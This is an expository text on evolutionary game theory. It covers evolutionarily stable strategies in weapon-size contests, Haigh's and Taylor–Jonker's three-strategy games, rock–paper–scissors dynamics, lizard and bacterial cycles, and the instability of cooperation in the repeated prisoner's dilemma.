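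A recent model of bacterial weapons also has an ESS. Some bacteria use a structure called the type VI secretion system to inject toxins into their neighbours. In the simulations in *The evolution of tit-for-tat in bacteria via the type VI secretion system*, a strain that fires faster than its rival can invade, but only up to a certain rate. Above that rate, firing harms the strain more than it helps, and the slower strain invades the faster one. The study uses this turning point to calculate an evolutionarily stable firing rate.

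### Animals that pay different prices for the same weapon

Like random growth, differences in how well fed animals are can restore a pure ESS. A well-fed animal gives up less to grow a large weapon than a starving one does, and it may not know how well fed its future opponents are. Metzger notes that differences in what animals give up are equivalent to the differences in the value of the prize that produced a pure ESS in waiting contests.

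Let the prize be worth 1, and let a weapon of size x cost x/v. An animal's condition v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose that everyone grows a weapon of size v²/2. An animal in condition v that grows the weapon appropriate to condition w beats every opponent in worse condition than w, so it earns

w − w²/(2v)

An animal's payoff is largest when w = v. Departing from the rule lowers its payoff by (v − w)²/(2v), so the rule is a strict equilibrium and an ESS. Animals in the best condition spend 0.5 and always win. Those with v = 0.5 grow weapons a quarter as large, spend 0.25 and win half the time.

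Weapon sizes would again vary widely, but here animals in better condition always have larger weapons, whereas in the uniform mixture size is unrelated to condition. A biologist could therefore tell the two explanations apart by measuring weapon size and condition.

### Runaway growth and cycles of size

Maynard Smith and Brown found in *Competition and body size* (1986) that size may escalate without settling if success depends on being larger than others of the same species. An asexual population can go through cycles in which size escalates, small mutants that avoid the disadvantages of being large take over, and the escalation begins again. Size is more likely to increase irreversibly in species that reproduce sexually and carry two copies of each gene.

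They also found that a population cannot be stable if its animals are all one size or span only a narrow range of sizes. Enough environmental variation can produce a wider range even if all the animals are genetically identical, as in Parker's repair. Without such variation, costly fights between animals of similar size can do so. By the quadratic test, these costs help because they lower the payoffs for meeting one's own type relative to those for meeting another type, as the tie-breaking condition requires.

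Even escalation that stops can harm the population. A teaching project from the University of Helsinki considers a trait, such as body or weapon size, that slows population growth more the larger it is. The smallest value gives the fastest growth and the highest population density, yet selection may favour a larger one because being larger than others is an advantage.

### Harems and armament

Parker's second model suits males that risk death by growing large, because it multiplies the benefit of winning by the chance of surviving to compete. It predicts that males take greater risks when fewer of them hold all the females. Males should therefore be larger relative to females, and better armed, in species with larger harems.

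Suppose that the largest of n males mates with all n females, and that each male's growth varies by up to 10 units either side of the size he aims for. A male that aims for a size 0.1 units larger than the others increases his chance of being the largest by about half a percentage point, whatever the number of males. This gives him about 0.01 extra matings on average with two males, and about 0.05 with ten. Since the average male gets one mating in both cases, the extra growth increases his expected matings if it reduces his chance of survival by less than about 1 per cent with two males, or 5 per cent with ten.

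Red deer are an obvious candidate for this reasoning. Maynard Smith (1982) had them in mind for a related model in *Life history strategies and the size game*, in which an animal divides its resources between growth and reproduction. In late autumn, stags hold harems of up to 15 hinds. A stag's best growth schedule depends on how large the other stags are, so it cannot be worked out for one animal alone.

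A relationship between harem size and male size would support Parker's model only weakly, because other models in which large males win more females also predict it. A more specific prediction is that investment should be highest when most individuals are small and poorly armed, as often happens in species that grow throughout life. To test the change that gives the model an ESS, researchers would need to measure how much weapon size varies among genetically similar animals and how steeply the fitness cost rises with weapon size.

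The assumption that the larger animal always wins is too strong for at least some species. In the zebrafish fights discussed earlier, the larger fish usually won but sometimes lost. This favours models in which the chance of winning rises smoothly with size, although the uncertainty in these fights comes from the fight itself rather than from growth.

More costly fights can lead to larger weapons. *Exaggerated evolution of male armaments via male–male competition* simulated 100,000 generations of males that varied in body size. When weapon size increased steeply with body size, males evolved slightly larger weapons if fights were more costly. When it increased less steeply, more costly fights did not always have this effect. Changing the ratio of the loser's cost to the winner's made no apparent difference.

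### Looking larger than you are

If rivals judge each other by sight, an animal can also win by appearing large. Maynard Smith and Parker used the term "bluff" for this and gave manes and ruffs of hair as examples. Bluff can evolve when it increases apparent size with less harm to fitness than real growth would cause.

In one model, the harm from injury exceeds the value of the prize, and animals attack smaller opponents and yield to larger ones. A mutant that looks one size class larger than it is, but still behaves according to its real size, can always invade. Its opponents retreat whenever it is willing to attack, so it never has to fight. A mutant that behaves as if it were larger can often invade too.

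Bluff would lose its value if animals could judge an opponent's real size, but that ability does not always spread. A mutant with this ability has an advantage when an opponent looks equal but is actually weaker or stronger. It is at a disadvantage when an opponent of equal strength looks larger or smaller, because it treats the opponent as an equal but the opponent does not treat it as one. It may attack a rival that is certain to fight back, or yield to one that was about to leave. If both situations are equally common, the mutant can invade only if the harm from an injury is less than twice the value of the prize. Extensive bluff is therefore more likely to persist in species with dangerous weapons.

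Some biologists see arms races as evidence that evolution often stays away from equilibrium. In *Spectacular phenomena and limits to rationality in genetic and cultural evolution*, Enquist, Arak and colleagues (2002) simulated animals that evolved new appearances to manipulate others, while those others evolved resistance. The population was stable when only one appearance was possible, but with two or more, signals kept replacing each other. Enquist and colleagues argue that such instability requires animals to respond to what others do, and that it doesn't occur in games where everyone decides before interacting. Parker's original model is a counterexample, because each animal fixes its armament before it meets an opponent and there is still no ESS.

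## Three-strategy games with no stable strategy

The contest of size with levels of 0, 30 and 60 has no ESS, but its one equilibrium is neutrally stable. Some games with three actions have no equilibrium that is even neutrally stable. Haigh gave an example in the appendix to Maynard Smith's 1974 paper, which also contains the proof that games with two actions always have an ESS. Haigh called it a natural conjecture that larger games also have one, apart from trivial cases, and then disproved it.

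### Haigh's counterexample

The payoffs to the row action are:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Action 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Action 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

No pure strategy is a best reply to itself. If everyone plays action 1, residents earn 4 and a mutant that plays action 2 earns 5. If everyone plays action 2, residents earn 3 and a mutant that plays action 3 earns 4. If everyone plays action 3, residents earn 3 and a mutant that plays action 1 earns 5.

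Mixtures of two actions fail because one of the two always earns more than the other, whichever of them the opponent plays:

- Action 2 earns more than action 1, by 5 to 4 against action 1 and by 3 to 1 against action 2.
- Action 3 earns more than action 2, by 4 to 3 against action 2 and by 3 to 0 against action 3.
- Action 1 earns more than action 3, by 4 to 1 against action 1 and by 5 to 3 against action 3.

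An equilibrium requires the two payoffs to be equal. Haigh solved for the probabilities that would make them equal and got 2, 3/2 and −2, none of which can be a probability.

That leaves mixtures of all three. If an animal plays the actions with probabilities p, q and r, they earn the same when

4p + q + 5r = 5p + 3q = p + 4q + 3r

Replacing r by 1 − p − q gives 6p + 7q = 5 and 7p + 2q = 3. The only solution is p = 11/37, q = 17/37 and r = 9/37, or about 30, 46 and 24 per cent. Each action earns 106/37 (about 2.86) against this mixture, so the mixture is an equilibrium and every mutant ties with it on the first-order condition.

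The mixture is the only candidate for an ESS, and it fails the tie-breaking condition. Against an opponent that always plays action 3, the mixture earns 5 × 11/37 + 3 × 9/37 = 82/37, or about 2.22, while action 3 earns 3 against itself. The game therefore has no ESS.

The mixture in fact loses the tie-break to every mutant, however similar. Haigh built the payoff table from a sum of squares. Applied to a difference (x, y, z) between two strategies, the quadratic form is

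2(x + y + z)² + (x + y)² + (x + z)²

Since x + y + z = 0, this reduces to y² + z², which is how much more a mutant earns than a resident when each plays against a mutant. It is positive for every mutant, because a strategy that plays actions 2 and 3 as often as residents do must also play action 1 as often. A mutant that plays action 3 one percentage point more often than residents, and action 1 one point less, has an advantage of only 0.0001 when playing another mutant, but that is enough to prevent the mixture from being even neutrally stable.

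Maynard Smith reported that a simulated population playing a three-strategy game without an ESS "evolved cyclically without ever reaching an equilibrium". He added that every game he and his colleagues had so far considered as a model of a biological process had at least one ESS.

### Rock–paper–scissors

Haigh's game has the same cycle as rock–paper–scissors, in which each action beats one of the others and loses to the third. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, used a version of the children's game in which a draw costs a small amount ε. (In this game ε is the cost of a draw, not the mutants' share of the population.)

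| | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −ε | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | −ε | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | −ε |

Suppose ε is between −1 and 1, so a draw is better than a loss and worse than a win. The pure strategies and the pairs then fail for the same reasons as in Haigh's game. Playing each action a third of the time is the only equilibrium, and every strategy earns −ε/3 against it.

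In the quadratic test, wins and losses cancel, because whenever one player gains 1 the other loses 1. Only the draws remain, and the form is

−ε(x² + y² + z²)

If ε is positive, this is negative for every mutant, and the even mixture is an ESS. If ε is zero, every mutant ties with the mixture on both conditions, and the mixture is only neutrally stable. If ε is negative, so that a draw gives a small positive payoff, every mutant does better against its own kind than a resident does against that mutant. The game therefore has no ESS when ε is zero or negative.

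As in the Hawk–Dove game, selection against mutants similar to the ESS is very weak. With ε = 0.1, a mutant that plays rock 43 per cent of the time instead of 33, and paper and scissors equally often, has a disadvantage of only 0.000015 when it makes up 1 per cent of the population.

### Spirals and closed loops

Under the replicator equation, the population circles the even mixture. Rock gives way to paper, paper to scissors and scissors to rock. To see whether the circles shrink or grow, let x, y and z now be the three shares of the population and follow their product xyz. It is largest when all three are equal, and it falls to zero as any of them disappears. Its growth rate is

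ε[3(x² + y² + z²) − 1]

The bracket is zero at the even mixture and positive everywhere else, so the sign of ε decides the outcome:

- **ε above zero:** the product keeps rising, and the population spirals inward to the even mixture.
- **ε equal to zero:** the product never changes, as Chen and colleagues also find, and the population follows a closed loop.
- **ε below zero:** the product keeps falling, and the population spirals outward.

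Near the mixture, each circuit takes about 10.9 units of time. With ε = 0.1, the distance from the mixture shrinks by about 30 per cent each circuit, and with ε = −0.1 it grows by about 44 per cent.

On an outward spiral, the population comes closer and closer to being all rock, then all paper, then all scissors. No action ever disappears completely under the equation, but in a finite population chance eventually eliminates one. If rock disappears, for example, scissors beats paper and is soon the only action left. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* therefore describes the outward spiral as ending with a single surviving strategy.

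A theorem in *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* (2014) extends this to cycles with unequal payoffs. In a population that plays only one action, one of the other two actions earns more than the residents and the other earns less. The population converges to the equilibrium if the product of the three advantages is larger than the product of the three shortfalls. If it is smaller, the population approaches the boundary, where at least one action is missing. In Haigh's game the advantages are 1, 1 and 2, and the shortfalls are 3, 2 and 3. The products are 2 and 18, so the population spirals outward.

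### Why an ESS attracts, and when it fails to

An ESS always attracts nearby populations under the replicator equation. The proof that Cressman and Apaloo consider the most elegant uses a weighted version of the product above, in which each share x_i is raised to the power p_i, the probability of action i in the ESS p. This product is largest when the population is at p, and its growth rate is E(p, x) − E(x, x). Local superiority makes this rate positive near p, so the product rises and the population moves towards p. If p uses every action, the rate is positive for every other x, so p attracts every population that contains all the actions.

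The proof depends on continuous change. Suppose instead that generations are separate, and that each animal leaves c offspring plus its payoff. The population then moves in straight steps, and a straight step along a curved path ends slightly outside the curve. In rock–paper–scissors, the inward pull overcomes this overshoot only if

c > (1 + ε²)/(2ε)

With ε = 0.1, the even mixture is stable only if c is more than 5.05. If c is 1, a small displacement from the mixture grows by about 14 per cent per generation, even though the mixture is an ESS. If c is 10, contests affect reproduction less, so the population changes less each generation, and the displacement shrinks by about 0.17 per cent per generation. Cressman and Apaloo note that when c is 1, the even mixture is unstable for every ε between −1 and 1.

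### A mixture that attracts without being an ESS

Taylor and Jonker also showed that a population can settle at a mixture that is not an ESS. Their example differs from Haigh's game only in what actions 1 and 2 earn against themselves, which is 2 and 1 instead of 4 and 3:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Action 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

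The only equilibrium is (15/35, 11/35, 9/35), against which every action earns 86/35, or about 2.46. It isn't an ESS, because against action 3 the mixture earns 102/35, or about 2.91, while action 3 earns 3. Yet under the replicator equation nearby populations spiral in to the equilibrium, and a small displacement shrinks by about 78 per cent per circuit.

Suppose each animal plays a single action and a few extra players of action 3 join a population at the equilibrium. Action 3 earns slightly more than average, so it becomes more common at first, as its win in the tie-break suggests. But action 1 earns 5 against action 3 and increases faster. As action 1 spreads, action 2 earns more, and the population circles back, ending closer to the equilibrium than it started.

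The outcome is different if every animal inherits the mixture and randomises. Mutants that always play action 3 then compete only with residents that play all three actions in fixed proportions. The mutants do better whatever their share of the population, and they replace the residents completely. Cressman and Apaloo state the general result that a mixture is an ESS exactly when it attracts the population under the replicator equation for every set of mixed strategies the animals might inherit. The ESS is therefore the right condition for stability if animals can inherit mixed strategies, but it is stricter than necessary if each animal plays one action.

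Changing only the payoffs for meeting the same action is enough to produce all three outcomes:

| Payoffs of actions 1, 2 and 3 against themselves | Equilibrium | ESS? | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 3 (Haigh) | (11, 17, 9)/37 | no | spirals outward |
| 2, 1, 3 (Taylor and Jonker) | (15, 11, 9)/35 | no | spirals inward |
| 2, −1, 3 | (19, 11, 7)/37 | yes | spirals inward |

In these games, the equilibrium attracts nearby populations if animals there would earn less, on average, against their own type than against a random opponent. Haigh's game fails this condition, since they would earn 3.30 against their own type and 2.86 against a random opponent, but Taylor and Jonker's game meets it, with 1.94 and 2.46. An ESS must do more, because it has to win the tie-break against every possible mutant. A circling population moves through every direction in turn, so it can still approach the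 equilibrium when some directions pull it outward, as long as the inward pull in the rest is stronger.

Taylor and Jonker varied the payoff of action 2 against itself and found that the equilibrium is an ESS only if this payoff is below 0, but attracts the population whenever the payoff is below 3. At exactly 3, both products are 6 and the population can follow any of a family of closed loops. Just above 3, the population spirals outward to the boundary. Taylor and Jonker expected it to settle into one particular loop around the equilibrium there, but the theorem about products rules this out.

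### The case against looking only for an ESS

Biologists who use game theory often write down a game, find its ESS and treat it as the outcome that evolution will produce. In *The Limits of ESS Methodology*, the philosophers Huttegger and Zollman (2010) accept the definition of an ESS but object to this practice. They argue that a population can reach a different outcome, and that a researcher who looks only for an ESS will miss it.

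Maynard Smith accepted that biologists need to study change directly when a game has no ESS or more than one. In both cases, they discover the problem when they look for an ESS. Huttegger and Zollman (2013), in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, argue that looking for an ESS can also mislead when a game has exactly one. Their main example is the Sir Philip Sidney game, which Maynard Smith devised to explain honest begging. A child is either needy or healthy and can send a costly signal. Its parent sees only the signal and decides whether to give up some food.

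Suppose parent and child have a relatedness of one half, so each counts half of the other's gains and losses as its own. Giving up the food lowers the parent's own payoff by 0.2, while receiving it raises the child's by 0.8 if the child is needy and 0.3 if it is healthy. After subtracting half of the parent's loss, a needy child gains 0.7 and a healthy one 0.2. If signalling lowers the child's payoff by an amount between these two figures, only a needy child benefits from signalling, and honest signalling is the only ESS. But in some of the cases Huttegger and Zollman studied, fewer than 20 per cent of randomly chosen starting populations reached honest signalling. Populations were more likely to reach states in which no child signals. These states are not ESSs, because parents that would respond differently to a signal do equally well when no child sends one.

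If the signal costs only 0.1, healthy children gain by begging too, and the game has no ESS. It can still have an equilibrium with partly honest signals. If one child in ten is needy, for example, then at this equilibrium needy children always signal, healthy ones signal four times in nine, and parents respond to half the signals. Parents and children have distinct roles, so by Selten's theorem this mixture cannot be an ESS. Yet Huttegger and Zollman report that populations starting near such an equilibrium keep circling close to it. In comparable cases, more starting populations also seem to end up near such an equilibrium than at honest signalling.

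Huttegger and Zollman conclude that high cost, the usual explanation for why honest signalling persists once it exists, also makes it unlikely to evolve in the first place in the same model. This is a strong objection to using an ESS as a prediction. It is a weaker objection to Maynard Smith's original argument, which they acknowledge was only about why signalling is stable.

### The defence of the concept

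Taylor and Jonker expected biologists to keep using the ESS despite their own counterexample, and gave four reasons. The ESS is easy to work with and extends to games with infinitely many strategies. It requires no assumption about exactly how payoffs affect growth. Many games in biology have only two actions, and in those games an ESS is the same as an attracting equilibrium. The games biologists had studied also seemed to have enough ESSs to account for what they observed.

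The second reason is the most important, because biologists rarely know how payoffs affect growth in a real population, but it holds only partly. The even mixture of rock–paper–scissors can lose its stability merely because generations are separate. Cressman and Apaloo also describe continuous rules that give fitter strategies higher growth rates, but under which populations starting near the ESS of rock–paper–scissors spiral outward and settle into a loop. Huttegger and Zollman's claim that an ESS attracts nearby populations under any such rule is therefore too broad.

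Huttegger and Zollman call the evolutionarily stable strategy and other equilibrium concepts "indispensable tools" for a first understanding of a game, but ask researchers to follow the population's path as well. This seems right for games with three or more actions, and it often takes little extra work. For a cycle of three actions, for example, it is enough to compare two products.

The fourth reason depends on evidence from nature. Huttegger and Zollman answer it with two cases that have the structure of rock–paper–scissors, one in lizards and one in bacteria. But a cycle in which each type beats another does not show that a game has no ESS, because rock–paper–scissors has one when a draw lowers both players' payoffs.

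### Side-blotched lizards

Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are very aggressive and defend large territories, and blue males defend smaller ones. Yellow males resemble females and sneak matings on other males' territories. Sinervo and Lively followed these lizards from 1990 to 1995 on a sandstone outcrop 250 metres long. From 1991, they mapped the home ranges of 62 to 127 males a year, using more than 9,000 sightings in all, and estimated each male's success from the females whose ranges overlapped his. Hilbe (2025) reproduces their 1996 report in *An introduction to evolutionary game theory*.

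Blue was common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995. The effects of neighbours matched this order. In 1992, each orange neighbour reduced the number of females a blue male had sole access to by 0.11 on average, but increased the number for a yellow male by 0.23. Blue males gained a share of 0.25 females for each yellow neighbour.

This is good evidence that each colour can beat another, but a single circuit in five years is too little data to tell a closed loop from a spiral. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* notes that the oscillation looks slightly damped, which would suggest an inward spiral, and that the model matches the field data only qualitatively.

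Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, had much more data. They combined about 25 years of records from the original population with 14 years from three others, which researchers had founded with different mixtures of colours. One began with 52 per cent orange alleles (gene variants) and another with 56 per cent yellow. The team estimated a full payoff table from the yearly changes.

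The table confirmed the cycle, with yellow doing best where orange is common, blue where yellow is common, and orange where blue is common. But each colour does worst where it is common, which strongly favours a stable mixture. Friedman and colleagues identify an ESS at about 38 per cent orange, 40 per cent blue and 22 per cent yellow. In constant conditions, even a population far from this mixture would reach it within eight years, apart from sampling error. They attribute the continuing oscillations to changes in temperature and population density, which move the equilibrium from year to year. The lizards are therefore evidence of cyclic dominance, but the best available estimate is that their game has an ESS.

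That estimate may need revision because it treats the colours as three inherited alleles. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) found only two genetic variants behind the colours, one for orange and one for blue. Yellow males appear to develop from the same genetic background as blue ones. If so, the replicator equation is wrong to assume that a yellow male simply passes on his strategy. In Corl and colleagues' simulations, a rock–paper–scissors game preserved the different types better with two variants and flexible development than with three variants.

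### Colicin bacteria

Some strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* release colicin, a toxin that kills sensitive strains. Resistant strains survive the toxin and grow faster than the strains that make it, because producing it slows growth. Sensitive strains grow faster still, because resistance also slows growth. Each of the three types can therefore displace one of the others.

In 2002, Kerr and colleagues grew all three strains together and varied how far the cells could spread. According to the summary in *Multi-strategy evolutionary games*, all three survived when they competed and spread only locally, but one strain took over when they mixed widely. In the mixed populations, the toxin producers eliminated the sensitive strain, and then the resistant strain displaced the toxin producers.

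The experiment comes closer than the lizard study to showing that there is no ESS. The resistant strain isn't an ESS, since sensitive cells could have invaded it if any had been left. An outward spiral would also lead to the loss of two strains. But chance can remove a strain that becomes rare enough, even when the population is following a closed loop or approaching a stable mixture. The survival of all three strains on the plates doesn't show that a mixture of them is an ESS either, because the definition assumes that opponents meet at random, and cells on a plate compete mainly with their neighbours.

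### People playing for money

In the laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs, so they know in advance whether a game has an ESS. For *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) divided 360 students into 60 groups of six. Each group played 300 rounds, with new random pairs every round. A draw paid 1, a loss 0, and a win 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group.

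By the quadratic test, the even mixture is an ESS if a win pays more than twice as much as a draw. The game therefore had no ESS when a win paid 1.1 or 2, and had one at the three higher values. The groups tended to cycle from rock to paper to scissors at all five values, so cycles can persist whether or not a game has an ESS. Wang and colleagues explain the cycles by how players responded to winning, losing or drawing the previous round, rather than by the payoffs. In groups of six, one player's change of action also shifts the group's proportions by a sixth, so the group cannot settle as smoothly as a large population could.

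## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: mutants that behave identically

Haigh's game has no ESS because mutants do better against each other than residents do against them. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of cooperation between individuals who meet repeatedly. It has no ESS because some mutants act exactly as residents do, both against residents and against each other, and so earn the same payoff.

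In a single round, each of two players cooperates or defects without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs to the row action are:

| | against Cooperate | against Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Defect | 4 | 2 |

A player who cooperates gives up 1 and provides the opponent with 2. Defecting therefore earns 1 more whatever the opponent does, so it is the only ESS of a single round, although two cooperators would each earn more than two defectors. In the repeated game, the same two players go on to another round with probability w, so they play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. A strategy must specify a move for every possible history of earlier moves.

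### Tit for Tat against defectors

The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a tournament of this game, and Tit for Tat won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Against Tit for Tat, a player who cooperates gives up 1 now and gets 2 in the next round, if there is one. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile when 2w is greater than 1. Always Defect earns 4 in the first round and 2 in each later one, while residents earn 3 in every round, so Tit for Tat resists it when

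3/(1 − w) > 4 + 2w/(1 − w), or w > 1/2

With w = 0.9, an encounter lasts ten rounds on average, and the expected totals are:

| | Tit for Tat | Always Cooperate | Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 30 | 19 |
| Always Cooperate | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Always Defect | 22 | 40 | 20 |

In a population of Tit for Tat, Always Defect earns 8 less than the residents, but Always Cooperate earns 30, the same as they do. Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate also each earn 30 against Always Cooperate. Because they tie on both conditions for evolutionary stability, Tit for Tat is only neutrally stable.

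Leimar and McNamara report that researchers noticed this soon after Axelrod and Hamilton applied the game to biology in 1981. Axelrod had used a weaker test, which he called collective stability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*, this test consists of only the first-order condition, and Tit for Tat passes it.

### A response that never comes up

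The same problem affects every pure strategy. Two players with the same pure strategy always make the same move, so they never reach a round in which one cooperates and the other defects. A mutant that differs from the original strategy only in what it does after such a round therefore plays exactly as the original would, whether it meets the original or another copy of itself. All four payoffs in the ESS conditions are then equal, so no pure strategy is an ESS for any w above zero. Even Always Defect ties with a mutant that defects until its opponent cooperates and then cooperates in return.

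Mixing a few pure strategies does not produce an evolutionarily stable strategy either. If residents use n of them, each of these strategies faces at most n different sequences of opponents' moves, one for each type of opponent. But an opponent could make 2ᵗ sequences of moves in t rounds. With ten strategies, four rounds allow 16 sequences, so at least six never occur. A mutant that changes one strategy's response to one of these six ties with the residents on both conditions.

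That leaves strategies that keep randomising. If residents never make one of the two moves after some history that can occur, their response to that move is unused, and a mutant can change it. If they instead use both moves after every history, the strategy can be an equilibrium only if both moves are always equally good. Every strategy, including Always Defect, then ties with it on the first-order condition. But no strategy earns more against Always Defect than Always Defect does, so the residents fail the tie-breaking condition. The repeated prisoner's dilemma therefore has no ESS, pure or mixed.

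### Other games with several moves

The proof for pure strategies works in any game where players can respond to moves that residents never make. Even in a prisoner's dilemma with exactly two rounds, Always Defect ties with a mutant that defects in the first round and cooperates in the second only if its opponent cooperated in the first. Retaliator and Mouse tie for the same reason, as do parents that differ only in how they would respond to a signal no child sends.

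Limiting the available strategies can hide the problem. If Tit for Tat and Always Defect are the only options, Tit for Tat is a strict equilibrium when w is above 1/2. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes another prisoner's dilemma, which has a known maximum number of rounds and ends as soon as anyone defects. A strategy in that game is the number of rounds a player will cooperate before defecting. With the payoffs used here, defecting at once is a strict equilibrium, since a player who cooperates in the first round against this strategy earns 1 instead of 2. A strategy contains no instructions for what to do after defecting, so no mutant can differ only in those instructions.

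### Proofs from 1987 to 2016

A biologist might reasonably ignore a tie between strategies that behave identically. In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) proved a stronger result: if encounters last long enough, no pure strategy meets even a condition that allows such ties. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the condition, a mutant may tie with the residents, provided that the residents do at least as well as the mutant against every third strategy. Boyd and Lorberbaum thought their result cast doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions.

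Tit for Tat is not evolutionarily stable because of Tit for Two Tats, a more forgiving strategy that defects only after two defections in a row. The two strategies behave identically until they meet Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its opponent. Tit for Tat and Suspicious Tit for Tat take turns defecting, and Tit for Tat earns 24.2 when w = 0.9. Tit for Two Tats overlooks the opening defection and earns 28. A few suspicious players are enough to give Tit for Two Tats an advantage.

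With the payoffs used here, a similar example exists for every pure strategy when w is above 1/2. The third strategy opens with the move that residents never open with, and the mutant differs from residents only in how it responds. Suppose residents respond by defecting, while the mutant cooperates from then on. The third strategy cooperates in the second round, and afterwards cooperates only with opponents that cooperated in that round. From the second round on, the mutant earns 3 per round, while a resident earns 4 once and at most 2 per round afterwards, so the mutant does better by the same calculation as for Tit for Tat. If residents respond by cooperating, the third strategy can reward defection instead.

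Joseph Farrell and Roger Ware's *Evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1989) extended the result to finite mixtures of pure strategies. In 1994, Jeffrey Lorberbaum extended it to all strategies, including those that randomise after every history, again for long relationships.

Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak then examined what kind of stability is still possible. They used neutral stability, a condition that leaves out third strategies, and found that infinitely many strategies meet it. These include Tit for Tat when w is above 1/2 and Always Defect at any w, so neutral stability cannot predict whether a population will cooperate.

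García and van Veelen (2016) proved the most general instability result in *In and out of equilibrium I*. In repeated games where individual and collective interests conflict and another round is likely enough, every equilibrium has a neutral mutant whose spread gives a further mutant a selective advantage. This further mutant can invade by selection, whereas Boyd and Lorberbaum's third strategy has to be present already and may do badly itself.

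### From Tit for Tat to Always Defect

Suppose a population plays Tit for Tat, w is 0.9, and Always Cooperate appears. The two strategies behave identically and earn the same payoff, so selection favors neither, and Always Cooperate can become common by drift. If its share reaches m, an Always Defect mutant earns 22 + 18m while everyone else earns 30, so the mutant does better once m exceeds 4/9. For any w above 1/2, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2w), which never exceeds one half.

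García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, use this sequence to illustrate an indirect invasion, in which a neutral mutant enables another strategy to invade. They write that Always Defect will take over once Always Cooperate is abundant enough, but the share required for a takeover is much higher than the share at which defectors first gain an advantage. Let x be the share of Tit for Tat and z the share of Always Defect. With the payoffs above, the replicator equation gives

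dx/dt = xz(9x − 1)

Tit for Tat therefore increases whenever defectors are present and x is above 1/9. If Always Cooperate has drifted to 60 per cent, defectors multiply at first by exploiting it. But they also reduce its numbers relative to Tit for Tat, which earns 9 more than Always Cooperate against each defector. Once too few Always Cooperate players are left to exploit, the defectors disappear, leaving Tit for Tat more common than before. Defectors take over only if Tit for Tat has fallen below 1/9.

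Drift seldom goes that far. In a population of 900, a single Always Cooperate mutant has a 1 in 400 chance of ever reaching 400 copies, enough for defectors to gain an advantage, and a 1 in 800 chance of reaching 800 copies, enough for defectors to take over. But mutants keep appearing, so over a long enough time one will spread that far.

Frequent mutation can slow this process. If mutation keeps introducing defectors, Always Cooperate always does worse than Tit for Tat, so it cannot drift freely. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) finds that mutation promotes cooperation in the infinitely repeated game, and notes that much earlier work assumed mutations to be vanishingly rare. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* finds that mutation makes cooperative equilibria more robust against neutral invasions.

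### The way back to cooperation

A population of defectors is vulnerable too. Suspicious Tit for Tat behaves exactly like Always Defect in such a population, so it can spread by drift. García and van Veelen then introduce a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent. With w = 0.9, it earns 18.1 against Always Defect, less than the 20 that defectors earn from each other. Against Suspicious Tit for Tat it earns 28, because its cooperation in the first round leads both players to cooperate in every later round.

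The new strategy can invade once Suspicious Tit for Tat makes up more than about 19 per cent of the population. Defectors then disappear, and the population settles at eight of the new cooperators for every suspicious player. Cooperation is almost universal, but a neutral mutant can spread here too. Van Veelen had already found, in *Evolution of Strategies in Repeated Games with Discounting*, that indirect invasions can increase or decrease cooperation.

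García and van Veelen tested whether populations move back and forth in this way. Their simulated players used finite automata, simple machines that make a move and then change state according to the opponent's move. The automata could have any number of states, and a series of small mutations could turn any automaton into any other. In populations of 512 and 1,024, with w = 0.75 and one mutation per 10,000 offspring, cooperation repeatedly collapsed and recovered. García and van Veelen conclude that more sophisticated strategies cannot prevent these cycles, and that the amount of cooperation depends mainly on which mutations are likely. This result explains why different strategies have done well in different simulations of the game. A strategy that is common at the end of a short run may be common only at that stage of a cycle.

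### Mistakes that expose the difference

If players sometimes make the wrong move, responses that would otherwise never be used can affect payoffs. Robert Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) that a pure strategy can then be an ESS if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Always Defect and a modified version of Tit for Tat both meet this condition.

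Ordinary Tit for Tat does not qualify, because it retaliates after a mistake when forgiving would earn more. Suppose w = 0.9 and one of two Tit for Tat players defects by mistake. If the other retaliates, they take turns defecting, and the retaliator can expect 25.8 from then on. Forgiving the mistake would have restored cooperation and earned that player 30. In the modified version, a player who defects by mistake accepts one round of retaliation without hitting back. The injured player then earns more by retaliating (31) than by forgiving (30).

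Rare mistakes protect this strategy only weakly. When players make the wrong move once in a hundred rounds, an Always Cooperate mutant misses about 0.09 opportunities to retaliate per encounter. Each is worth 1, so the mutant loses about 0.09 out of a total of roughly 30. This disadvantage does not depend on how rare the mutant is, but it shrinks in proportion as mistakes become rarer.

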